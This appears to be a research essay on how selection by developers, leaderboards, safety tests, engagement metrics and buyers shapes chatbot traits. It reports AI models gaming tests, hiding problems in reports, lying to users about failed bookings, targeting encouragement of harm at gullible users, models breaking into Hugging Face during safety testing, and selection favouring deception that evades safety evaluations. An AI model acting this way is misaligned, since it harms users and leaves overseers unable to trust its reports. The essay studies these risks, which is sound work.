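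All of this assumes that somebody measures the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and testing on more users would not have made up for that. A person who talks to a chatbot for hours every day because it confirms a delusion counts as a retained user, so the harm can improve the version's score.

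The more versions a developer compares at once, the more of the winner's lead is likely to be luck. Even if five finalists are all exactly as good as the current model, there is up to a 12% chance that at least one will look significantly better.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

This problem became public in a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors ask a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. A 17-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of votes, and a 100-point lead to about 64%.

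*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and found that a few companies tested many unreleased variants under code names and could publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had ten private variants between January and March 2025, while academic laboratories had none.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are identical, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much uncertainty, the best of 27 identical copies would on average appear about 20 points better than it is.

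The paper's simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect. It puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, the company behind the site, objects that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and notes that the two Aya scores lie within each other's margins of error. It estimates the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the boost disappears as new votes come in.

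Luck fades with new votes, as LMArena says, but variants usually differ, so the developer is also selecting for whatever visitors prefer. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, although the margins overlap here too. LMArena considers it good that the site helps companies find their best models, and says elsewhere that code-named tests help them learn what to release. Whether this is good depends on which other traits come with a high score. Suppose flattery correlates at 0.3 with a variant's score, and both are normally distributed. The top scorer of 27 variants will then be about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the average variant, and the top scorer of three about 0.25. New votes will not remove this effect, because the winner really is more popular.

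Voters on LMArena favoured a version of Meta's model that people could not download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised for human preference. The site then added the public version as a separate entry. The attention that the customised version earned went to a product line whose downloadable model had different weights.

A leaderboard can influence training as well. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

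Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy of 30 April 2026, a score based on votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that previews a model publicly on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that the site had quietly dropped and only 47 that it had officially listed as retired. But the policy expressly lets companies test several variants and withdraw them, whereas Singh and colleagues had wanted a ban on withdrawing scores and a cap of, for example, three variants at a time. Pre-release testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside about 400 public models.

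### Safety tests as selection

Safety tests are also a form of selection, since developers drop or retrain the candidates that fail. This reduces the number of bad models, but a growing share of those that remain are bad in ways the tests can't detect.

A developer might have 100 candidate models, of which 70 are sound, 20 have an obvious flaw and 10 have a hidden flaw that rarely appears in tests. If a safety test catches 18 of the models with obvious flaws and one with a hidden flaw, 81 models pass, 11 of them flawed. The share of flawed models falls from 30% to 14%, but hidden flaws now account for nine of the 11 flawed models, up from a third before the test. Running the same test again would catch few of them.

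If the developer retrains the 19 models that failed, some will become sound and others may merely learn to pass. If more than one merely learns to pass, hidden flaws become more common than they were at the start, but the total number of flawed models still falls unless all 19 do. Safety testing therefore doesn't make models worse on average, but developers may take a pass as stronger evidence than it is, particularly after several rounds with the same test.

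In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated this process over many generations without using language models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value (its effect on the world) and an alignment signal (how good it looks to an evaluator). Models with higher signals leave more copies. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good but does harm.

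When signal and value are uncorrelated, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start, and selection raises the share to about 35%. As in the example above, this happens because selection removes beliefs that look bad, so harmful ones that look good make up more of what is left. With a perfect correlation, deceptive beliefs disappear. In a version with separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, the deceptive cluster started at 10% of the population, and the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32%. Comparing these two figures somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the 10% counts only the cluster, while the 32% counts every harmful belief that looks good, including strays from the other clusters.

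Eicher also compared several remedies with a baseline. Gradually improving the evaluators cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the models' test scores, which a company under commercial pressure might not accept. Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs, with no other remedy, lowered the models' true value. Only the combination of better evaluators, changing tests and mutation both cut the deceptive share, by 8.7 points, and raised true value without lowering test scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it's unclear whether all three are necessary.

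The simulation leaves out an important part of real development, which is that developers can discover harm in use and withdraw the model. In the simulation, only the test penalizes harmful beliefs, so the results are evidence of what a weak evaluation does when it is the only filter.

Training might produce the variants that such a filter would favour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motivations centred on performing well in training and evaluations. Current models hard-code answers to specific test cases or play down problems in their work. A fitness-seeking model would have a reason to behave well in any safety test it recognised. The post describes its analysis of where this might lead as inherently speculative.

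### The comparison with antibiotic resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect control selects for evasion. They base this warning on a comparison with antibiotics, in a passage of their PNAS paper that Boudry quotes. A drug kills the susceptible bacteria, while any resistant ones survive and multiply, so widespread use promotes resistance.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) adds that antibiotic concentrations too low to stop susceptible bacteria from growing can still select for resistant ones, which is why doctors try to diagnose quickly, choose the right drug and avoid unnecessary exposure. Researchers have also exposed bacteria to antibiotics under controlled conditions to learn how resistance is likely to evolve, and the paper suggests that a similar principle may apply to AI. The equivalent for a developer would be to run a safety test on many variants over many rounds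 in a closed laboratory, retrain those that fail, and record how the survivors pass.

The comparison with antibiotic resistance holds for a release pipeline only if some candidates are better than others at passing tests without being safe, and if later models inherit that ability. Developers can delete an entire line of models and restart from an older checkpoint, whereas doctors cannot return the bacteria in a hospital to their state before penicillin. But AI is harder to manage in another way, because AI agents can reason about the future, as *Interactive Alignment* acknowledges. A capable model might work out what a test is for, instead of depending on a lucky mutation as bacteria do.

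Boudry replies that developers retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later releases, but this covers only the deception they find. Whether other deception survives depends largely on how they check the retrained model. If they retrain a model on its failures and then repeat the same test, a pass may mean that the model has improved or that it has learned the test. Developers can distinguish the two by using a second test that played no part in training or in earlier choices between versions. If scores rise on the familiar test but stay flat on the reserved one, selection has been favouring models that pass the familiar test without improving more generally.

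### The retirement of GPT-4o

Developers make their last selection when they withdraw a model, and users can push back at this stage. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from its release on 13 May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating, and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

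*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from those days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why people protested than of how many users agreed with them.

For the next six months, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available but limited its role. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 posts from the campaign, reports that from September 2025 the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and said they hoped it would die soon.

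On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, the number would be several times as large. The percentage was low partly because OpenAI had made another model the default and restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, who had to select it. Low use is a reasonable ground for retiring a product, but it isn't independent evidence of what users prefer when the company choosing between models also controls which one users see first.

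OpenAI's *Model release notes* still give low usage as the reason for retiring models, citing "limited usage" for GPT-4.5 in June 2026 and the reasoning model o3 in August. Users also continue to protest. In November 2026, fans of GPT-5.6 complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

Users' attachment therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards this as a safety problem in itself, since a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. The model doesn't need to plan this, because warm models will last longer if warmth makes users fight for them. The effect on later models may be greater than the effect on GPT-4o's retirement date, because OpenAI said that the protesters' feedback had directly shaped the personalities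 of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A trait can therefore persist after the model that made it popular is retired. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o's harmful false agreement persisted, since a developer can try to remove it and keep the warmth.

Some users tried to preserve the model themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people who used the API, which gives outside programmers access to OpenAI's models, to train their own version on the original. But Wu notes that on 17 February 2026 OpenAI removed the API version that followed ChatGPT's later updates. It never issued a dated copy of that version, so the newest dated copy is from November 2024. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, campaigners were still active in October 2026, and one proposed that OpenAI publish the weights. If it did, the company could no longer retire the model.

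### Models kept for internal use

Developers use some models only for their own research and engineering. Employees then select between these models by giving each one more or less of their work. They probably care less about warmth than ChatGPT's users do, and more about finished code and successful experiments. This should weaken the pressure towards flattery and strengthen the pressure to look successful. An engineer who can't check every result may prefer the agent that reports fewer problems, even if it does so by hiding some.

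Comparisons between internal versions also involve fewer people. A company with 3,000 employees can assign 1,500 to each version, which is enough to detect a change in a 40% rate only if the change is about five percentage points or more. Each employee may give the model hundreds of tasks, so counting tasks rather than employees helps, but mistakes that one person's habits provoke will cluster. Internal versions also lack a large group of outside users who could complain within hours, as happened in April 2025.

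A model with no outside users can still pass on its habits if the developer trains later models on its output. OpenAI's training, for example, includes ideal responses written by existing models. The fitness of an internal model that supplies such responses depends on how much of its output the developer reuses, and a harmful habit that began in an internal tool could reach the public in a successor.

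A model can cause harm outside the company even before it is released. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their safety. It also reports that the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate such models. If these researchers run fewer tests as a result, they will miss rare failures first, for the same reason that a small A/B test misses them.

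## Engagement and retention as the measure of success

When OpenAI chose between versions of GPT-4o, it gave weight to how many users came back each day. Companies that make chatbots for entertainment and companionship rely on such measures even more, because a casual chat has no correct answer to check. Two of them, Chai Research and Meta, have published detailed accounts of how they used people's behaviour to decide what their chatbots would say. Both companies made their products more engaging, but neither reported how often the chatbots agreed with false statements or whether users were better off. The evidence on those questions therefore comes from other researchers.

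### What the measures count

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures for Chai's app, where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends per session. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who talk to the chatbot on the 30th day after their first conversation.

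Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's chat characters, use two other measures over a seven-day test. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user is active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. For n users and D days:

breadth = (1/n) Σᵢ [(1/D) Σ_d Y(i,d)]

depth = Σᵢ S(i) / Σᵢ A(i)

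Here Y(i,d) is 1 if user i is active on day d and 0 otherwise, S(i) is the user's total activity over the week, and A(i) is 1 if that total is above zero. A lift is the percentage by which the test group's figure exceeds the control group's. If users were active on 20% of days, a breadth lift of 8.8% would raise that to 21.8%.

Depth can mislead because it leaves out users who stayed away. Suppose 50 of 100 users in the control group send 1,000 messages in a week, for a depth of 20 messages per active user. A new version drives away ten casual users who would have sent two messages each. Depth rises 22.5%, to 24.5, even though total messages fall to 980. Breadth also falls, so a company that looks at both measures will notice.

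Retention is usually what a company wants to raise, but it takes a month to measure, and the same people have to stay on the same version throughout. Chai could compare conversation lengths in twelve hours if there were enough sessions, which allows up to 60 chances to select a version in the time one retention test takes. Chai therefore tested for length first, and ran the retention test only on candidates that beat the previous best. This works if the versions that make conversations longer also bring people back.

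### Chai's reward model

Chai's chatbot ran on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, which the company had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The chatbot drafted four candidates for each reply, and the user saw only the one that a smaller reward model scored highest. The reward model was trained on millions of past exchanges to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. No one had to label these exchanges by hand, because a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it.

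The chatbot's weights stayed the same throughout. The reward model learned from earlier users' responses and selected among the chatbot's drafts in later conversations.

Irvine and colleagues compared this system with the same chatbot without a reward model, using groups of 10,000 new users. They report that conversations became up to 70% longer and that retention rose by more than 30%. Both figures are relative, so if 10% of users returned on day 30 without the reward model, about 13% would return with it. With four drafts per reply, the largest gain in length from a reward model was 51%. Going from four drafts to 16 made conversations another 14% longer, which would bring the total to about 70%. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, so length also depended on things other than what the chatbot said.

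In a separate 30-day test, the researchers compared three reward models that predicted different events, such as the user pressing a button to ask for a different reply.

| What the reward model favoured | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| Replies after which users continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Replies that users do not ask to replace | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Replies that meet both conditions | +16.8% | +30.3% |

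Avoiding replies that users rejected had little effect on conversation length, but it improved retention about twice as much as keeping users talking did. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points each, so the difference in retention between the first two rows is probably real but not certain. Under Chai's usual rule, a model like the one in the second row would have lost to the first on conversation length, and nobody would have measured its retention.

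### Meta's fifteen generations

Meta's characters are the best-documented commercial lineage of this kind. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight ran after it on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Each cycle went roughly as follows.

1. Engineers sampled conversations with the current version, filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and capped any one character at 3% of the sample.
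2. Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. They also rewrote poor replies and flagged needless refusals.
3. Engineers trained reward models to predict the annotators' choices. They trained smaller models to predict what users would do, such as answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.
4. Several existing models wrote candidate replies to users' messages, and the highest-scoring replies became training examples.
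5. A new model learned from these and other examples, starting from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. It then learned from pairs of better and worse replies, mainly to fix urgent problems of safety and style, and went through reinforcement learning against the reward model.
6. Engineers compared candidates on fixed tests, then ran an A/B test for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one.

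Conversations with the new version then supplied data for the next cycle. Because training started from Llama 3.1, the versions seem to have inherited from one another mainly through data: the chosen replies, the annotators' judgements and the reward models built on them.

A chatbot's habit can persist even when the reward model does not score it. In one experiment, engineers stripped all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the emojis in earlier turns of its training conversations.

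The public versions had these lifts, with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) |
| V9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) |
| V10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) |
| V11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) |
| V12 | +0.1% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) |
| V13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) |
| V14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) |
| V15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) |

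Six of the eight versions were ahead of the baseline on both breadth and depth, though Nie and colleagues summarise the result as seven. Seven were ahead on each measure, but V8 fell short on breadth and V12 on depth. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 were significantly ahead on both.

Some of the gains came largely from images rather than conversation. V9 introduced image generation on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as all of V9's changes together. In V10, the characters began to send pictures unprompted, which the researchers consider the main reason for that version's success.

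### The release that failed

V12 came out in November 2024. Breadth stayed flat and depth fell, although the reward model had predicted a large improvement. On conversations from real users, it scored V12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly but unreliably, which is overfitting.

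They then adopted a rule that the reward model should prefer a new version less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. They write that V13 to V15 followed this rule, but their appendix lists V14 at 68.1%, and V14 had the largest breadth lift of all. The gap between real and internal conversations may be a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, but a single failed release isn't enough to set a threshold for either measure.

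The A/B test did catch V12, because the reward model's error lowered engagement. As with GPT-4o, an error that pleased users would have passed.

Meta's engineers found several such biases in user signals. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups came to favour flattery. Users also rarely rewarded clarifying questions, even when these led to better answers later. The proportion of positive reactions differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that the model could score well by identifying the use instead of assessing the reply. The engineers decided against using these signals as a direct target for reinforcement learning, but kept two of them, thumbs-ups and whether the user continued the conversation, to help rank candidate replies.

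They tracked many side effects. In a test with mildly adversarial users, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. The share with positive sentiment rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8. Scores on MBPP, a test of basic programming, fell from 70% in V8 to 56% in V14, which looks like a correlated response, since people chatting with fictional characters have no reason to select for worse code. The reported refusal rates for harmless requests from real users are inconsistent, falling from over 20% to under 5% in the main text but from 48.8% to 20.4% in the appendix.

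The published measures don't include false agreement, users' well-being, dependence on the characters, or whether people were still returning after the test week. Some of the tracked measures are hard to interpret without these. For example, replies became less "preachy", which could mean the characters lectured people less or had stopped correcting them.

### Pleasing users in simulation

Experiments with simulated users can measure what Meta's account leaves out. They mostly study training on users' reactions rather than selection between finished models, but a loop like Meta's contains both.

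In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations and learned from the highest- and lowest-rated ones. The four settings were therapy-like talk, booking a trip with a tool that failed, advice on a risky action, and political questions.

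The model had been safety-trained and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to take drugs or steal if they wanted to hear that, and telling people that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the model learned to give them that encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that looks at averages would have trouble noticing this. If the thumbs-up rate among that 2% rose from 40% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by only one point, and the other 98% of users would have no reason to complain.

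The remedies did not work well. Adding ordinary safety data, even up to 75% of the training mix, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on public tests. Using another model to remove conversations it judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original.

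Williams and colleagues argue that their result holds if even a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. It seems plausible that some users would reward validation and lies they can't detect at once, but it is less clear that they would keep doing so over longer periods. Most conversations in the experiment lasted one or two turns, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten, so the experiment resembles selection by thumbs-up more than selection by monthly retention.

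### Who else gets the flattery

A chatbot often can't tell which users want flattery. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this case by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open-weight model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers changed only their share between runs, from 0% to 50%. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The verdict went against the writer in half of the posts.

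Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this at 34–36%. The figure rose by 3.1 points for every ten-point increase in the share of seekers according to one automated judge, and by 4.4 according to another. The model also endorsed more of the writers who were not at fault and distinguished the two groups as well as before, so it had lowered its standard for taking someone's side.

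The lower standard applied to everyone, including people who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong. Among at-fault writers, endorsement rose by 11 points for those who made this request and 13 points for those who made no such request, a difference within the margin of error. When users' goals were visible during training, the model behaved much as Williams and colleagues had found. It endorsed at least 96% of posts from users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. A chatbot that remembers its users is probably closer to this second case, and one that doesn't is probably closer to the first.

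This also limits the protection that users with different tastes provide. In the simulator's default mix, a quarter of the users wanted validation and the rest had other goals, such as reflecting on what had happened. But the model seldom gave a challenging reply during training, so the other users had few chances to reward one.

The study used one main model and one kind of simulator, and its observational evidence is mixed. When writers who were at fault asked for honesty, five of six usable models that other groups had trained for empathy and released sided with them more often than their base models did. But the researchers had predicted this for two particular models, and it held for only one of them.

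### Warmth and error

Selection for engagement might harm honesty even if nobody rewards false agreement, because people may prefer a friendly chatbot. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) fine-tuned five models on real conversations in which the answers had been rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. It then tested the original and warm models with questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

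Warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the problem.

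Fine-tuning itself can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers. Depending on the model and condition, errors ranged from three points above the original to 13 points below it. This makes warmth the likely cause, although the warm and cold texts may have differed in other ways. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), just instructing two models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

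If users select for warmth, errors can rise as a correlated response. Ibrahim and colleagues did not show that users do select for warmth, because they did not measure whether people would return to the warm models more often. The campaign to save GPT-4o suggests that some people would.

### What users reward

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), human participants had more trust in a sycophantic model's competence and integrity. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people over several weeks. Sycophantic conversations felt good at the time but did not make them humbler about their opinions or closer to the people in their lives. Given a choice, a majority still picked the sycophantic model over more balanced ones because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

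Users object to some kinds of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates it into three components and correlates each with trust. People trusted a chatbot less if it seemed obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and more if it seemed excited, but uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01 and 0.02). A company that selects on users' reactions might therefore remove the fawning tone that made GPT-4o notorious but keep the uncritical agreement.

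Time spent is a particularly poor guide to welfare. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations of people who had become caught up in delusions. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used social chatbots intensively at the start of the study tended to do so later, and that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Both findings are correlations, and people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely.

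### The case that sycophancy comes from earlier training

Most researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference alignment, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of training. It measured whether each checkpoint gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

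By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy it had after preference alignment. Preference alignment raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The example answers also outnumbered the preference data by 7 to 43 times, and the four datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy in each model were all sets of example answers. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on agreement with opinions, came in one model from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has no obvious connection with pleasing people.

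This is good evidence against the idea that a model is honest until users' preferences corrupt it. We can't infer much from it about what selection for engagement does afterwards, because these models' preference stages did not use return rates or conversation length from a deployed product. The model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment likewise sided with a third of at-fault writers before training, and the share of validation-seekers then determined how much more often it did so.

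The stages are also hard to separate. In Meta's loop, the example answers for supervised fine-tuning include replies that scored highest for engagement, so selection had already acted on them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own models, because larger models that had already gone through preference alignment wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Finding the stage where sycophancy enters therefore doesn't identify who selected for it.

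If most sycophancy comes from the example answers, a company could remove much of it by choosing better examples, without changing how it measures success. But the sycophancy might return under continued selection for engagement.

### Whether retention punishes bad advice

Measuring success over a longer period might solve the problem. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a goal in favour of whether people got what they came for. The company also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. On this view, a chatbot that gives bad advice will lose the people who follow that advice, so retention should favour honesty even if thumbs-ups don't.

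Some evidence supports this. In Chai's results, a model that avoids disappointing replies can do better on day 30 than one that prolongs conversations. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions of ChatGPT, in which some users said they had stopped trusting it and one regretted believing its praise for a project that failed. But only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, while about 10% were positive about the sycophancy.

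Bad advice lowers a chatbot's retention only if users discover that the advice was bad, blame the chatbot and stop using it, and if enough of them do so to outweigh the users who stay because they enjoy the flattery. Suppose a flattering version raises monthly retention from 40% to 41% among users it doesn't harm, and seriously harms 1% of users, all of whom leave. Overall retention is then 0.99 × 41%, or about 40.6%, which is still higher than without the flattery. The flattering version would have to drive away about 2.4% of users to cancel its gain. Many harms affect a smaller share of users than that, and harmed users often stay.

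Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count retention targets among the pressures that keep chatbots focused on short-term satisfaction. They want companies to offer an optional mode, trained and evaluated on later outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's own goals. They admit this is difficult because such outcomes appear slowly and are hard to observe at scale or attribute to any one reply. Retention can also conflict with the user's interests however long the developer waits to measure it. Retention figures count a person who solves a problem and no longer needs the chatbot as a loss, just like a person who leaves in disgust.

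### Tests that would settle the question

A company with enough users could test the retention argument. It would randomly assign new users, with their consent, to a candid version of its assistant or a more agreeable one that is equally fast and capable, and keep them on it for six months. It would compare retention after one day, one week, 30 days and 180 days, and later ask users how the advice had turned out. If the agreeable version led in the first week but trailed by the sixth month, measuring retention over a longer period would help. If it still led after six months, even among people who had received bad advice, retention would not guard against selecting for agreeableness over candor.

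The dispute over the origins of sycophancy needs a different experiment. Researchers could start with two models, one trained on ordinary example answers and one on answers screened to remove sycophancy. They would then put some copies of each model through several rounds of selection for engagement, and other copies through the same number of rounds with survivors chosen at random. If the screened model became sycophantic only under selection for engagement, cleaning the data once would not be enough. If it stayed candid, Yang and colleagues' remedy would look much stronger.

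If Meta still has its 15 versions, it could get a preliminary answer with less work by running all of them on posts like the ones Zhang and colleagues used, where the writer's fault is known. It could then check whether endorsement of at-fault writers rose with engagement. The versions differ in many other ways, so a rise would not prove that selection caused it. But if endorsement stayed flat across eight public releases, that would be evidence that a company can select for engagement without making its chatbot more sycophantic.

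## Agents kept or dropped on cost and sales

A business that uses an AI agent to process invoices or write sales pitches cares more about what the agent costs and brings in than about engagement scores, which suit companion chatbots. Managers try several models, system prompts and ways of connecting an agent to other software. They drop the combinations that cost too much or sell too little, and copy the best one to other teams. The buyer is the selector, and the heritable unit is usually the prompt and the surrounding code, because the buyer can keep these when it replaces the model.

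### How often businesses switch

The best data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which covers Microsoft's cloud service Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter's ten most-used models in December 2025 had about 60% of its traffic, and none of them had existed that February. A leading model typically held first place for only a few months.

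Much of this turnover is between models from the same company. Anthropic's new Sonnet models took their users mainly from older Sonnet models, and MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* concludes that new models rarely draw demand from rival developers' customers. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still used a single model for over 90% of their work, which suggests that they tried alternatives and then kept one. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, so its figures probably overstate how fast a bank or a hospital would switch.

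Price matters most when the products are nearly identical. Many companies, called hosts, run the same open-weight models on their own machines and sell access. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price for a model by 10% gets slightly over 10% more traffic for that model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. That figure probably understates the effect of price, because expensive models tend to be better. Still, buyers seem to choose a model for what it can do and then look for a cheap host.

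*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared hosts that ran the same model on the same task and found that their accuracy differed substantially. Price had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05) but a strong negative one with response time (−0.61), so buyers who pick the cheapest host will tend to get slower answers, but not less accurate ones on average. Selection on price therefore neither favours inaccurate hosts nor removes them.

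Surveys consistently show that managers are concerned about cost, but the results differ on how much it changes what they do. In EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026), a poll of at least 500 American decision-makers, most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach because of token costs. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), only about 20% of respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI. According to Dataiku, a software company with an interest in the subject, 55% of chief information officers have switched models at least once, mainly to save money. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) describes some of the firms that have moved.

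Providers' pricing also determines which part of an agent's work a cost-cutting manager will target. According to Demirer and colleagues, the median model's output tokens cost three times as much as its input tokens, and reasoning tokens, which a model uses to work through a problem before answering, are the most expensive to provide. Cutting a token of the agent's reasoning or output therefore saves a buyer more than cutting a token of its instructions. Falling prices have not removed this pressure. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but buyers moved to better models, so the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant.

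### What a charge on tokens selects for

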